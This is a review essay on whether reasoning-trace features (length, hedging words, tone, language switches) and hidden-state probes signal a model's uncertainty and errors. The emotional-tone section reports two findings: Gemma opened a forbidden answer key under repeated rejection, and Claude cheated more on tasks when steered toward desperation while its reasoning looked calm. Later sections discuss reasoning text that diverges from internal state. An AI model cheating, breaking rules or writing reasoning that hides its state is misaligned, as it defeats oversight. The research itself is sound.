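Counting words ignores most of what a trace contains, such as which answers the model considered and why it rejected them. In *Read Your Own Mind*, Podolak and Verma (2025) tested whether a second model could use all of this. They gave 270 questions, a mix of factual recall and mathematics, to a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and had it state its confidence after traces of different lengths.

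The second model, GPT-4o-mini, read only the trace. It listed the candidate answers in the trace and estimated the probability that R1 would give each one. The researchers used the entropy of these probabilities as the uncertainty score. In their illustration, R1 reasons about where Charles Babbage was born, and GPT-4o-mini assigns a probability of 90% to Cambridge and 10% to London.

With the longest traces, the reader's score had an AUROC of 0.84 for detecting wrong answers, almost equal to the 0.85 for R1's own stated confidence. When R1 wrote no trace, its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.56. On factual questions, about 200 tokens of reasoning raised this AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84 with almost no gain in accuracy. Writing out alternatives seems to have helped R1 judge whether it was right without helping it find the answer.

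Podolak and Verma conclude that R1 had no internal measure of uncertainty that it could report directly, and that its stated confidence summarized the alternatives in its trace. But the rank correlation between the reader's scores and R1's was only 0.57, so the two often ordered the questions differently even though they predicted errors about equally well. The prompt had also told R1 to keep re-evaluating its confidence as it reasoned. One published trace includes the sentence "My confidence is high", so the reader may sometimes have seen an explicit report of R1's confidence.

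Without a trace, R1's confidence ratings were poor, but its answer probabilities still contained information that could predict errors well. When the researchers sampled ten answers per question without any reasoning, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.88. The experiment shows that a long trace can contain enough information for a reader to predict errors about as well as the model's own rating does.

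### How faithfully traces express confidence

Wording that predicts errors may not reveal the model's confidence, so Gani and colleagues compared the wording of traces with the model's internal state. They scored how decisive each step sounded and estimated the model's confidence in that step in three ways. The first estimate used the probabilities of the most likely tokens. The second also used hidden states to carry uncertainty forward from earlier steps. For the third, they restarted the model from the beginning of the step, sampled ten continuations, and counted how many were consistent with the original.

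How closely decisiveness tracked confidence depended heavily on how confidence was estimated. Across whole traces, decisiveness had a rank correlation of 0.63 with token-based confidence but only 0.10 with sampling consistency. For individual steps, the correlations were 0.45 with token-based confidence, 0.21 with the hidden-state estimate and 0.16 with sampling consistency.

Token probabilities may match the wording best because they describe how the model chooses its words. After "maybe" or "alternatively", a model could continue in many ways, so its probabilities may spread out even if it would reach the same conclusion each time. Sampling consistency, which measures whether the model would make the same claim again, is closer to what a reader wants to know, and the wording revealed very little about it.

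The wording was also a poor guide to accuracy across subjects. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on DeepSeek-R1's reasoning traces had an average decisiveness of 0.67 on legal questions and 0.68 on HLE, but it got 76% of the legal questions right and 6% of the HLE questions. QwQ-32B's wording was equally decisive on HLE and on a set of multi-step reasoning problems, although its accuracy was 11% on HLE and 65% on the reasoning problems.

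Some of the hesitation in reasoning traces seems to be a style that models learn in training. Gani and colleagues compared two ordinary chat models with versions trained on traces from DeepSeek-R1. The trained versions had learned to question and correct themselves in writing, without a matching fall in token-based confidence. On graduate-level science questions, the decisiveness of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 0.80 to 0.46, while its confidence rose from 0.74 to 0.79. Qwen2.5-7B also became much less decisive, but its confidence fell only modestly.

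Hidden states may still distinguish right traces from wrong ones. *From Stories to Features* (2026) measured two uncertainty-related features inside Qwen3-8B as it worked on mathematics and science questions. Their levels were similar at the start of right and wrong traces, but near the end they fell sharply in right traces and stayed high in wrong ones. Harder questions could account for some of the difference, and the features may partly reflect doubtful words already in the trace.

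### Discourse words and changes of language

A model's tone can shift without any hedging, for example through its choice of discourse words, which mark how one step relates to the last. In *Oops, Wait*, Hwang, Heo and colleagues (2026) measured the probabilities that models assigned to such words at the start of each paragraph in their reasoning traces. A 32-billion-parameter model distilled from R1 gave "Therefore" an average probability of 4.1% in correct traces and 1.6% in wrong ones. "Alternatively" averaged 3.7% in correct traces and 9.0% in wrong ones, and "Wait" was also more probable in wrong traces.

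The pattern was similar in distilled models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters but varied with the training method. For example, "The" was more probable in correct traces for the distilled 32-billion-parameter model but in incorrect traces for QwQ-32B. A list of warning words made for one family of models could therefore be misleading for another. The comparison also pools different problems, so "Alternatively" may partly indicate that a problem has several possible approaches.

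Models sometimes switch languages partway through a reasoning trace. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* found more mixing on harder tasks across several models and languages, including more on college mathematics than on elementary mathematics. But the language of the prompt can affect mixing far more than difficulty does. In *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* (2025), QwQ-32B-Preview mixed languages in 77.4% of its responses to Chinese mathematics prompts and 0.6% of its responses to English ones. Longer traces, which were more common on harder problems, had only slightly more switches relative to their length.

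Models can also switch languages for reasons other than trouble with the problem. *Think Multilingual, Not Harder* (2026) found that they often switch to quote part of the prompt and then reason about it. They may also switch to a language they handle better, much as multilingual people do. A single switch into English is therefore weak evidence of difficulty unless the reader knows how often that model switches on easy questions in the same language. None of the studies described here tests whether a shift from formal to casual wording predicts errors.

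### Emotional tone

Vanhoyweghen and colleagues also tested whether emotional tone predicted accuracy. They had another model, o3-mini, rate the most positive and most negative emotion in each trace from −1 to 1 and note which came first. Each trace's score was the difference between the two ratings, positive if the tone became more positive and negative if it became more negative. A trace that moved from −0.1 to 0.2 would score 0.3.

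On Omni-MATH, accuracy was highest at a score of about 0.1, which indicates a slight rise in tone, and was lower at scores further from this in either direction. On HLE, tone made no difference to accuracy. Claude's traces tended to become slightly more positive and R1's slightly more negative, although the two models had similar accuracy. Adding tone and hedging rates to the 25 words did not significantly improve the neural network's predictions. The study relied on a single model's ratings of emotion and had no human ratings to check them against.

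Stronger emotional language seems to depend more on the model than on the difficulty of the task. In *Gemma Needs Help*, Soligo, Mikulik and Saunders (2026) gave nine models tasks that included impossible number puzzles and repeatedly told them their answers were wrong. A judge rated the frustration in each response from 0 to 10. After seven rejections, more than 70% of the conversations with Gemma 3 27B reached at least 5, compared with less than 1% for every model outside the Gemma and Gemini families, even though those models were failing at the same impossible puzzles.

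Training explains much of this difference. Gemma, Qwen and OLMo expressed similar amounts of distress before instruction training, but instruction training increased it in Gemma and reduced it in the other two. Tone can also change greatly without a loss of ability. When the researchers then trained Gemma on 280 pairs of responses to prefer calm ones, the share of highly frustrated responses fell from 35% to 0.3%, and its scores in mathematics and reasoning did not fall.

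In *Functional Welfare for AI Safety*, Jhaveri, Johnson and colleagues (2026) compared Gemma's tone with probes for frustration and desperation in its hidden states. On impossible puzzles, repeated rejection made Gemma's replies sound much more frustrated, but the frustration probe did not change significantly. Rejection also made Gemma more likely to break rules, mainly by opening a forbidden answer key. Both probes helped predict when it would do so, but ratings of how frustrated its text sounded did not. Rejection did not make Gemma worse at correcting arithmetic errors, so even a real change in its state need not lead to more mistakes.

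A model's internal state can also change while its tone stays calm. Researchers at Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write stories about 171 emotions and found a direction in its hidden states for each one. The Decoder reports that pushing the model towards "desperate" made it cheat more on tasks, although its reasoning sometimes looked calm and methodical. Pushing it away from "calm" produced outbursts in capital letters. A reader watching for agitation could therefore have missed the effect of the push towards "desperate".

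## Does a longer text mean a harder problem or a less certain model?

Length is the easiest surface feature to measure, because counting tokens requires no word list or judge. Interpreting it is harder, because a model might write more when a problem needs more steps or when the model is uncertain of the answer, and training can also make it wordy about everything.

### Padding in short answers

In *Verbosity ≠ Veracity*, Zhang, Das and Zhang (2024) gave 14 models questions whose correct answers had at most three words. Most of the questions involved finding a fact in a long document. They told the models to answer as concisely as possible and counted any response longer than three tokens as verbose. They called this behaviour verbosity compensation, comparing it to the way people hesitate when unsure.

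Every model gave verbose responses, from 14% of the time for Llama-3-70B to 74% for Mistral-7B. These responses were less accurate than concise ones. On questions about research papers, the share of the correct answer's words they contained was 28 percentage points lower, even though a longer response has more chances to include those words.

The researchers measured the open models' uncertainty with perplexity, which is the inverse of the geometric mean of the token probabilities, so a mean of 0.6 gives a perplexity of 1.67. For closed models, they sampled several answers and measured how much the answers differed. Verbose responses came with higher uncertainty on all five sets of questions.

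The three-token limit counts quite different responses as verbose. Asked for the size of a dataset, one model wrote "It is very large", which avoids the question. Another, asked what costumes some teenagers had to wear, listed "Pig, donkey, rabbit", which looks like an attempt to cover several guesses. But "Pistacia has more species" also counted as verbose, although it gives a single (wrong) answer in a full sentence. The comparison also mixes questions, so harder ones could have produced both the verbosity and the uncertainty. Even so, when Zhang and colleagues used verbosity to decide which questions to pass to another model, it worked better than uncertainty scores.

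### Trace length as a warning of errors

Reasoning traces can vary in length much more than three-word answers can. In *Trace Length is a Simple Uncertainty Signal in Reasoning Models*, Devic, Peale and colleagues (2025) tested six reasoning models on ten sets of questions. Longer traces more often ended in wrong answers, and on average length predicted errors almost as well as the confidence the models stated when asked. For OpenThinker2-32B, trace length predicted errors with an average AUROC of 0.73, ranging from 0.62 on graduate-level questions to 0.81 on trivia.

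Length and stated confidence were only loosely correlated, so combining them helped. The researchers rescaled each measure to have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, then added them. For the four larger models, the sum predicted errors better than either measure alone in 110 of 120 comparisons.

Their explanation involves "forking tokens", their term for tokens such as "maybe", "perhaps" and "wait", where the model's next-token entropy is high on average and the text could easily have gone another way. In two of the models, the number of forking tokens in a trace had a typical rank correlation above 0.8 with its length. For OpenThinker2, that count predicted errors about as well as length did, with an average AUROC of 0.74. Even the count of a single word, usually "maybe", averaged 0.72, although the researchers chose the best word for each set of questions after seeing the results.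 A long trace might therefore be one in which the model had many chances to change direction. But the count of almost any common word rises with length, so the correlation doesn't show that forks make traces long.

Harder problems may need longer traces, so it helps to compare attempts at the same problem. *ShorterBetter* (2025) used 150 mathematics problems and two small models distilled from DeepSeek-R1, with ten attempts per problem. On problems that a model solved only some of the time, its wrong attempts were longer than its right ones by an average of 5,541 tokens for the 1.5-billion-parameter model and 5,910 for the 7-billion-parameter one. A few extreme attempts could account for much of these large gaps, because an attempt that gets stuck in a loop is both very long and wrong.

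The effect may be smaller in stronger models. In *Think Deep, Not Just Long*, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) had models attempt each problem 48 times, then compared the majority answer from the shortest half of the attempts with that from the longest half. For GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort, the shortest half scored 0.1 to 4 percentage points higher on four tests. For Qwen3-4B, a much smaller model, the gap reached 10.6 points on one of those tests. This evidence is only indirect, because voting can hide differences between individual attempts.

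Length still predicts errors in models from 2026. Braun and colleagues tested Gemma 4, Qwen3.5 and Magistral on four sets of questions and pooled the models' results. The median wrong trace was 1.33 to 4.79 times as long as the median right one, depending on the question set. But the lengths of right and wrong traces overlapped substantially, and the average AUROC was 0.69. Part of the largest ratio could come from the pooling, if the model that usually writes the longest traces also makes the most mistakes.

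*Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (Althoubi, 2026) reports the highest figures. On MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, output length had an AUROC between 0.838 and 0.929 in all eight models tested.

Some companies hide their models' reasoning traces, but users can still notice how long a model takes to answer. *Quantifying the speed-accuracy trade-off of large language models* timed six systems on multiple-choice questions in oral and maxillofacial surgery. OpenAI's reasoning model o3 took a median of 2.5 seconds when it was wrong and 2.0 when it was right. GPT-4o, which doesn't write a trace first, took 0.2 seconds either way. The delay from a hidden trace is therefore somewhat like a person's pause before answering, but o3's times for right and wrong answers overlapped too much for a user to infer much about any one answer.

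### Where length fails

Length was a much weaker confidence signal outside MATH-500. When Althoubi tested it on four other sets of questions, its AUROC fell by between 0.079 and 0.220, depending on the model. For six of the eight models, no other signal in the study had a larger drop.

The format of the answer accounts for much of the variation. The AUROC of length was between 0.757 and 0.965 on mathematics problems with open-ended answers, but between 0.521 and 0.798 on multiple-choice questions. Multiple choice also limits how well any signal can do, because a lucky guess counts as right. Suppose a model has accuracy a on questions where a random guess succeeds with probability c, and that it either knows the answer or guesses at random. The share of answers it knows is

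K = (a − c) / (1 − c)

and the highest possible AUROC is

K/a + ½ (1 − K) c/a

The first term is the share of right answers that come from knowledge. A perfect signal would always rank these above the wrong answers. The second term covers lucky guesses, which no signal can distinguish from unlucky ones. Gemma 3 12B got 38.6% of a set of four-option science questions right. On these assumptions, it answered only 18% of the questions from knowledge, and no signal could have reached an AUROC above 0.735. An AUROC of 0.6 on such a test is therefore a better result than it would be if 1.0 were possible.

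Trace length is also a weaker signal on very hard questions. Vanhoyweghen and colleagues found in 2025 that it did not predict accuracy on Humanity's Last Exam, where their two models nearly always failed. Devic and colleagues also found that length became less informative on questions that their models usually got wrong. If nearly every question is too hard for a model, most of its traces may be long whether or not it reaches the right answer.

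In some settings, longer traces go with better answers. *Can Large Language Models Infer Causal Relationships from Real-World Text?* (2025) reports modestly higher scores with longer traces for most of the models tested. Claude Opus 4.5, for example, scored 0.50 on the quarter of problems with its shortest traces and 0.58 on the quarter with its longest. But the correlations were weak, below 0.2 even in the two models where they were statistically significant.

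The direction can even reverse within one model. GPT-OSS has a setting that tells it how much effort to put into reasoning, and Chen and colleagues tested it at three levels. They sorted the responses into five groups by length and correlated length with accuracy across the groups:

| GPT-OSS-120B | Low effort | Medium effort | High effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | −0.17 | −0.68 | −0.76 |
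| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 0.50 | −0.37 | −0.96 |
| HMMT 2025 (mathematics) | 0.87 | −0.79 | −0.97 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 0.68 | −0.34 | −0.97 |

The sizes of these correlations mean little, because correlations across five averages look far stronger than correlations across individual answers, but the change of sign is striking. At low effort, the model may often stop too soon, so its longer attempts are more thorough. At high effort, it has time to finish most problems, and the longest traces may be mainly those where it never found a solution. Someone who learned to distrust long traces at high effort would be misled at low effort.

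*SELFDOUBT*, a 2026 method for detecting errors from reasoning traces, assumes that trace length is inconsistent across models. To interpret a trace's length, a reader therefore needs to know how long that model's traces usually are on similar questions at the same effort setting.

### Does reasoning training create the signal?

Devic and colleagues concluded that longer text does indicate a less certain model after reasoning training. All their models came from Qwen2.5, so they could compare how versions from before and after this training handled the same questions. Length predicted uncertainty only slightly better than guessing before the training, but became a useful predictor afterward.

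One possible cause was that GRPO, a common algorithm for training reasoning models, divides the learning signal from each response by the response's length. A long wrong answer therefore gets a smaller penalty per token than a short one, which could train a model to write longer answers when it is wrong. The researchers trained a small Qwen model once with GRPO and once with a variant that removes the division. Averaged over ten sets of questions, the AUROC of length was 0.56 before training, 0.585 after ordinary GRPO and 0.59 after the variant. The division is evidently not needed for the effect, but the effect in this experiment was small.

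Althoubi disputes the conclusion. Althoubi tested two sizes of Qwen3, each with and without a reasoning trace, along with two Olmo models trained to reason and two Gemma 3 models that were not. On MATH-500, length had an average AUROC of 0.872 with reasoning and 0.878 without. The highest value, 0.929, came from Gemma 3 27B. Althoubi had predicted that length would be more informative with reasoning, and reports that the prediction failed.

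Qwen3 is the weaker half of the comparison because it has the same weights in both modes, so it has had reasoning training even when its traces are switched off. The Gemma models are the better test, and they show that length can predict errors without such training. Wang found something similar in DeepSeek-V3, which doesn't write a separate trace but still gave longer outputs when it was wrong about how items in a problem were related.

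Althoubi's explanation is that length can be informative only where it varies. A mathematics solution can take three lines or three pages in any model, but Devic and colleagues mostly used multiple-choice or short factual questions. This explains why length is informative in mathematics even without reasoning training. It doesn't explain why training improved the signal on the same questions in Devic and colleagues' study. Both results make sense if reasoning training also leads models to write at length about trivia, so that length begins to vary there too. On that view, training extends an existing signal to new kinds of question.

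The same disagreement applies to hedges. Althoubi counted words such as "maybe", "wait" and "perhaps" in Qwen3-8B's solutions to MATH-500, and the count predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.807. After adjustment for length, the AUROC fell to 0.474, slightly worse than guessing. Althoubi concludes that hedge counts predict errors only because longer texts contain more hedges, and that length also explains the results for forking tokens.

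Most of the signal in a raw count of hedges seems to come from length, but probably not all of it. When Althoubi divided the number of hedges by the length of the text, the AUROC was 0.611, close to the 0.65 implied by the share of hedged sentences in DeepSeek-R1's mathematics traces. The two ways of allowing for length give different answers, and the adjustment may have removed some of the signal along with the length. Braun and colleagues also counted distinct doubt words and compared traces of similar length. The AUROC was 0.52 for Gemma 4, 0.54 for Qwen3.5 and 0.59 for Magistral, so a little signal seems to remain in some models.

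### Changing the length but not the answer

Length does not reflect only a model's uncertainty, since it is easy to change one without the other. *Do Thinking Tokens Help or Trap?* (2025) describes an experiment that made a small model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 less likely to use words such as "wait", "hmm", "maybe" and "alternatively". Its responses became about 1,000 tokens shorter at every level of difficulty, with very little loss of accuracy. The experiment did not measure the model's certainty, but much of the omitted text had evidently done little to help the model find the answer.

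Braun and colleagues lengthened reasoning traces without adding any information. They asked Gemma 4 questions such as "What color is snow?" and recorded its answers without any reasoning. Then they asked again, but filled the reasoning trace with up to 20,000 tokens of counting ("1, 2, 3, 4..."), followed by the same answer. They did this for 24 questions at 100 different lengths, and checked each time that the model would still have chosen the original answer.

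The answers stayed the same, but several standard measures of uncertainty changed a lot. Measures that sum a quantity over every token rose with length, because each number in the count added a little to the total. Measures that average over tokens, including mean next-token entropy, fell, because the numbers in the count are very predictable and lowered the average. The same answer about snow could seem more or less uncertain depending on the measure. A reading of the model's hidden state at the end of the trace changed only modestly before levelling off.

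This experiment shows that length by itself does not make a model unsure, and that researchers can mistake length for uncertainty even when they use token probabilities. But the task of counting to 20,000 determined the length of Gemma's text. When a model writes a trace freely, the length could still depend on how uncertain the model is about its answer.

### Comparison with human thinking time

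People also take longer over harder problems, so researchers have compared human response times with the length of models' traces. De Varda and colleagues found that the problems that took people longest also tended to produce the longest traces (*The cost of thinking is similar between large reasoning models and humans*, *PNAS*, 2025). For DeepSeek-R1, Hu and Wang (*Effort as Ceiling, Not Dial*, 2026) give an average correlation of 0.57 for problems of the same kind, and a correlation of 0.97 across the averages for seven kinds of task.

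Critics replied that such a correlation could arise without any similarity in how people and models reason. Vankov and colleagues pointed out that GPT-OSS-120B writes long traces even for 2 + 2, and that changing its effort setting hardly affected its accuracy on five of six tasks. They suggested that trace length reflects a learned tendency to be wordy.

Hu and Wang tested this on two GPT-OSS models. The correlation with human response times was nearly the same at every effort setting, but this is weak evidence of stability because the setting barely changed the length of the traces on these fairly simple tasks. Their arithmetic results are more convincing, because trace length varied with the problem in specific ways that a fixed habit of wordiness would not produce. Harder sums, such as those with three numbers instead of two, had longer traces than easier ones in 47 of 48 comparisons.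 People are reliably slower when they have to carry a digit in a sum written in numerals, but not when the sum is written in words, and GPT-OSS-120B's traces showed the same pattern.

Training affects this similarity to people. Hu and Wang cite earlier work in which models trained to imitate other models' traces kept the long format, but their average correlation with human times was only 0.34, compared with 0.64 for the models they imitated. Yet Devic and colleagues found that length predicted errors in some models that had also learned by imitation. Trace length can apparently help predict a model's errors even when it doesn't closely track how hard people find the problems.

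Wang asked a further question, which is whether people and models also spend their time alike on a single problem. The study used the data from de Varda and colleagues, with six reasoning models and three kinds of task. On the visual puzzles, traces were again somewhat longer where people took longer, with rank correlations of 0.16 to 0.30. Wang then compared right and wrong attempts at the same problem. The table converts the results into percentages:

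| Task | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Visual puzzles | Right attempts 27% longer | Wrong attempts 26% longer |
| Intuitive reasoning | Right attempts 11% longer (could be chance) | Wrong attempts 39% longer |
| Relational reasoning | Right attempts 52% longer | Right attempts 36% longer |

On the first two tasks, people tended to spend more time on attempts they got right, while models tended to spend more on attempts they got wrong. The third task doesn't fit this pattern, but the models made very few errors on it. When Wang analysed people and models together on the problems they shared, the models' wrong attempts were longer on that task too. The figures for models compare different models on the same problem, not one model's correct and incorrect attempts.

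Hedging words such as "wait" and "hmm" were associated with errors on the visual puzzles, but not significantly so on relational reasoning.

Records of what people did on the visual puzzles help explain why their failed attempts were shorter. The fastest quarter of failed attempts had a median of 16 edits to the puzzle grid and the slowest quarter had 79. Some people seem to have given up early, while others worked hard and still failed. Wang interprets this with a standard account of when more thinking is worthwhile:

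value of continuing = expected improvement in the result − cost of the extra work

Suppose another minute would raise someone's chance of solving a puzzle from 30% to 35%, and a solution is worth 10 points to them. The expected gain is half a point, so they should continue only if a minute of their time is worth less than that. On this account, how long a person spends on a problem depends on whether more thought is likely to help, and a problem can be so hard that they should stop at once.

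There is good evidence that people do something like this. *Time Spent Thinking in Online Chess Reflects the Value of Computation* (Russek, Acosta‐Kane and colleagues, 2025) analysed more than 12 million games and found that players thought longer in positions where further thought was more beneficial. This tendency was more pronounced in stronger players.

Training may give reasoning models little incentive to stop, because admitting failure usually earns no reward, as Guan and colleagues pointed out. Wang similarly suggests that training could lead a model to continue after further search is no longer useful. A long failed trace would then reflect the model's learned stopping behavior as much as its uncertainty. To test this, Wang proposes giving the same model randomly chosen token limits on the same problems. If accuracy levels off while traces keep growing, the extra text contributes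 little to solving the problems.

### Effort inside the network

A token count weights every token equally, although "13" at the end of a calculation may be harder to produce than "and". A standard model runs the same number of layers for both, but its prediction may settle at an earlier layer for one than for the other. Chen and colleagues used this difference to define a measure of effort that doesn't depend on length.

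At each layer, they convert the hidden state into next-token probabilities, as if that layer were the last. They then compare these probabilities, p(l), with the ones from the actual last layer, p(L):

D(l) = H( ½ p(L) + ½ p(l) ) − ½ H(p(L)) − ½ H(p(l))

H is Shannon entropy. D is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are the same, and 1 bit when they have no token in common. A prediction settles at the first layer where D is 0.5 or less. If that layer is in roughly the last 15% of the network, the token counts as deep-thinking. In GPT-OSS-120B, which has 36 layers, this means layer 31 or later. The deep-thinking ratio is the share of such tokens in a response, so a 200-token response with 30 of them has a ratio of 0.15.

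In one example, words such as "and" and "is" settled early, while tokens that followed "+" or "=" settled late. The answer "13" also settled late at first, then gradually earlier as the model repeated it. This suggests the measure picks out places where the model is working something out.

Chen and colleagues tested the deep-thinking ratio with eight combinations of model and effort setting on four sets of hard mathematics and science questions. They again sorted responses into five groups, this time by each measure in turn, and correlated that measure with accuracy. The correlation averaged 0.687 for the ratio and −0.594 for length. The ratio's correlation was positive, as expected, in 30 of 32 cases. Its sign was more consistent than that of length's correlation, which reversed with GPT-OSS-120B's effort setting.

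The advantage over length is smaller than it first appears. Length has a correlation of 0.594 once the sign is reversed, compared with 0.605 for the best measure based on token probabilities. These correlations are across five averages, so they don't show how well a measure would do on a single answer.

It is also unclear whether the ratio measures difficulty. Responses with high ratios were right more often, but they should be wrong more often if harder problems required deeper processing. The ratio may partly reflect a trace's content. Restatements and stock phrases contain many tokens that settle early, so a trace full of them has a lower ratio even if the problem is very hard. A high ratio may therefore indicate that a larger share of the text is calculation.

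The ratio can at least help choose among attempts. With GPT-OSS-120B at medium effort, Chen and colleagues calculated it from the first 50 tokens of each of 48 attempts, abandoned the half with the lower ratios, and took a majority vote among the rest. This used about half as many tokens as a vote among all 48. On AIME 2025, accuracy was 94.7%, compared with 92.7% for the full vote. The test has only 30 problems, so the difference is less than one problem, and the clearer benefit is the reduction in tokens.

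## When a model writes "wait", has its internal belief changed?

Length and hedging rates describe a whole reasoning trace, but "wait" occurs at a particular point, so researchers can compare the model's hidden states before and after it. The word marks a real revision if the answer indicated by those states changes soon after it, and only the appearance of a revision if that answer stays the same.

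*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison for two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. It uses "belief" to mean the answer that a model's internal state favours at a given point, and how strongly. The questions all had four answer options. Some came from MMLU-Redux, a corrected set of exam questions in 57 subjects that mainly test recall, and the rest came from GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions.

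### Three ways to find the answer a model is heading for

An ordinary probe on a single token's hidden state hardly worked. It predicted R1's final choice 32% of the time, when guessing would give 25%. The researchers therefore used an attention probe, which draws on every token so far. It learns how much weight, a, to give each position t, and combines the hidden states into one:

pooled state = Σ aₜ hₜ

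The probe then turns the pooled state into a probability for each option. The researchers trained it on traces cut off at random points, using the option the model eventually chose, right or wrong, as the label. On new MMLU questions, it predicted R1's choice 88% of the time, averaged over all points in the trace. A probe trained on random labels scored 28%, which suggests that the original probe was extracting information already in the hidden states rather than solving the questions itself.

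Forced answering needs no training. The researchers cut off the trace, closed the reasoning and began the answer, so that the model had to supply a letter next. The probabilities of the four letters show which option the model favoured at that point. However, models rarely encounter reasoning that ends suddenly, and the smaller models handled this badly.

The third method uses only the text. Another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, read the trace up to the same point and named the option the trace seemed to be heading for, or "N/A" if the text did not yet favour one. It was instructed not to solve the question and to prefer "N/A" to an early guess.

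### Reasoning after the answer has settled

On MMLU, the probe and forced answering could often identify the final choice from the start of the trace, long before the reader could. Boppana and colleagues call it performative reasoning when a model keeps writing what looks like step-by-step work although its internal state already strongly favours one answer. *Reasoning Theater*, a summary by Goodfire, where most of the researchers work, adds that the term does not imply deception.

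To measure the mismatch, they compared how quickly each method's accuracy rose over the course of a trace. They took the difference between the two slopes at every 5% of the trace's length and averaged it:

| Model and questions | Probe against reader | Forced answer against reader |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, MMLU | 0.417 | 0.505 |
| DeepSeek-R1, GPQA | 0.012 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS, MMLU | 0.435 | 0.334 |
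| GPT-OSS, GPQA | 0.227 | 0.185 |

For R1, the difference almost disappeared on the hard questions, where the reader's accuracy rose about as fast as the probe's. For GPT-OSS, about half of the difference remained, so the text does not always match the hidden states even on hard questions.

A difference in slopes ignores a constant lead. If the probe's accuracy rises from 60% to 90% while the reader's rises from 40% to 70%, the measure is zero, although the probe was 20 points ahead throughout. On GPQA, the probe and forced answering were still ahead of the reader. The size of the MMLU gap also depends on the reader's instructions. The probe always gives an option, but a cautious reader will answer "N/A" until the text shows a preference. A reader allowed to guess from the question alone might have done nearly as well as the probe, because a capable model can answer many MMLU questions without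 the trace. The gap therefore measures information missing from the trace, some of which may be available without the hidden states.

Difficulty also depends on the model. When the researchers gave MMLU questions to smaller models distilled from R1, the final answer was harder to predict at the start, and the gap between probe and reader was smaller in the first half of the trace. For the smallest model (1.5 billion parameters), the probe's accuracy started near chance. This model seems to have had to work through questions that R1 could answer from memory.

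If the answer settles early, stopping the model at that point saves the remaining tokens. Boppana and colleagues tested this by ending the trace once the probe's confidence reached a threshold and taking the option the probe rated most likely. Goodfire reports that, with a 95% threshold, R1 used 68% fewer tokens on MMLU and kept 97% of its original accuracy. On GPQA, it used 33% fewer tokens with no loss of accuracy. So even on hard questions, where text and probe moved together, about a third of the text came after the probe could give the answer.

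### Two traces from DeepSeek-R1

One MMLU question was about the meaning of the term "New World Order". The probe gave option B a probability above 90% before R1 had written anything. R1 then wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, while the probe's reading stayed the same. The trace looks like a careful comparison, but nothing in it changed the answer R1 was going to give.

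Another question asked what Python 3 would output for `print tuple[0]`, given a list of five items. Python 2 would print the first item, but Python 3 requires parentheses after `print`. The probe first predicted option B, the Python 2 answer, and its confidence rose to 90% as R1 worked through the options. At step 38, R1 began to discuss the difference between the two versions, and the probe's prediction changed from B to C at about the same time, so the written realization did coincide with an internal change. Early exit at a 90% confidence threshold could have stopped R1 while the probe still predicted B.

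### How inflection points relate to confidence

The researchers then asked whether the first kind of trace or the second was typical. They had Gemini label each step that contained an inflection point, which could be a backtrack, a realization or a reconsideration. They also separated the traces in which the probe began at 90% confidence or more and never fell below it. For R1 on MMLU, 215 of 522 traces met this standard. The table gives the number of inflection points per step:

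| Traces | Reconsiderations | Realizations | Backtracks | All inflection points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confident throughout | 0.015 | 0.004 | 0.001 | 0.020 |
| All others | 0.033 | 0.009 | 0.003 | 0.045 |

Inflection points were a little less than half as common in traces where the model was confident throughout as in the rest. GPT-OSS showed a similar difference, with 0.053 inflection points per step in confident traces and 0.096 in the rest.

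This is good evidence of a relationship, but a much weaker one than the paper's abstract suggests. According to the abstract, inflection points occur "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief. But the rate of 0.020 in confident traces is far from zero, and the comparison group includes traces in which the model was unsure throughout and its belief never shifted much. R1's overall rate was 0.038 per step, so confident traces supplied roughly 28% of all steps and 15% of all inflection points. Seeing an inflection point should therefore lower a reader's estimate that the model was confident throughout from about 28% to 15%, which is useful evidence of doubt but far from proof.

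Gemini was also told to flag only genuine changes of course, so its labels should exclude a habitual "wait" before a routine check. Counting every "wait" might show a weaker relationship. And because the two groups of traces were for different questions, some of the difference may come from easy questions that gave R1 little to reconsider.

If an inflection point reflects a change of belief, the two should also occur close together. Boppana and colleagues counted a shift whenever the probability of the favoured answer changed by 20% between one step and the next, then searched the following ten steps for inflection points. For R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations were about twice as common after a shift as in windows without one, which is consistent with the text reflecting an earlier internal change, but this pattern did not appear on GPQA. For GPT-OSS, the order seemed to reverse, with inflection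 points tending to come before the shifts. The results also changed substantially with the length of the window and the size of shift that counted. Inflection points are more common in less confident traces, but they do not reliably mark where the belief changed.

*Characterizing Backtracking in CoT through Internal Probes and Surface-Level Features* studies what predicts a backtrack. Only 3–10% of the chunks of reasoning it examined contained one, and backtracks clustered together. Surface features identified them with an AUROC of up to 0.80. Probes on hidden states did better, and could also predict a backtrack in the next step. They caught up to 47% of upcoming backtracks while raising false alarms on 5% of the other steps. If one step in twenty is a backtrack, about a third of these warnings would be correct.

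The 0.80 measures how well text identifies backtracking, which is itself a property of the text, not how well backtracking reveals uncertainty. It is more informative that hidden states can predict backtracking before it appears, because this means the model's state often changes before the words do. But the model could just as easily be preparing to write a familiar kind of sentence as doubting its answer.

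### Most reconsideration leads back to the same answer

In *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026) counted how often three 32-billion-parameter models changed their answers. They marked every sentence in which a model arrived at an answer and could plausibly have stopped. Between 84% and 89% of traces contained only one distinct answer, but in those traces the model proposed it five to nine times on average. After a proposal in the middle of a trace, the next word was "wait", "but", "hmm" or something similar at least half the time. So in most traces, the model questioned its answer repeatedly but never proposed a different one.

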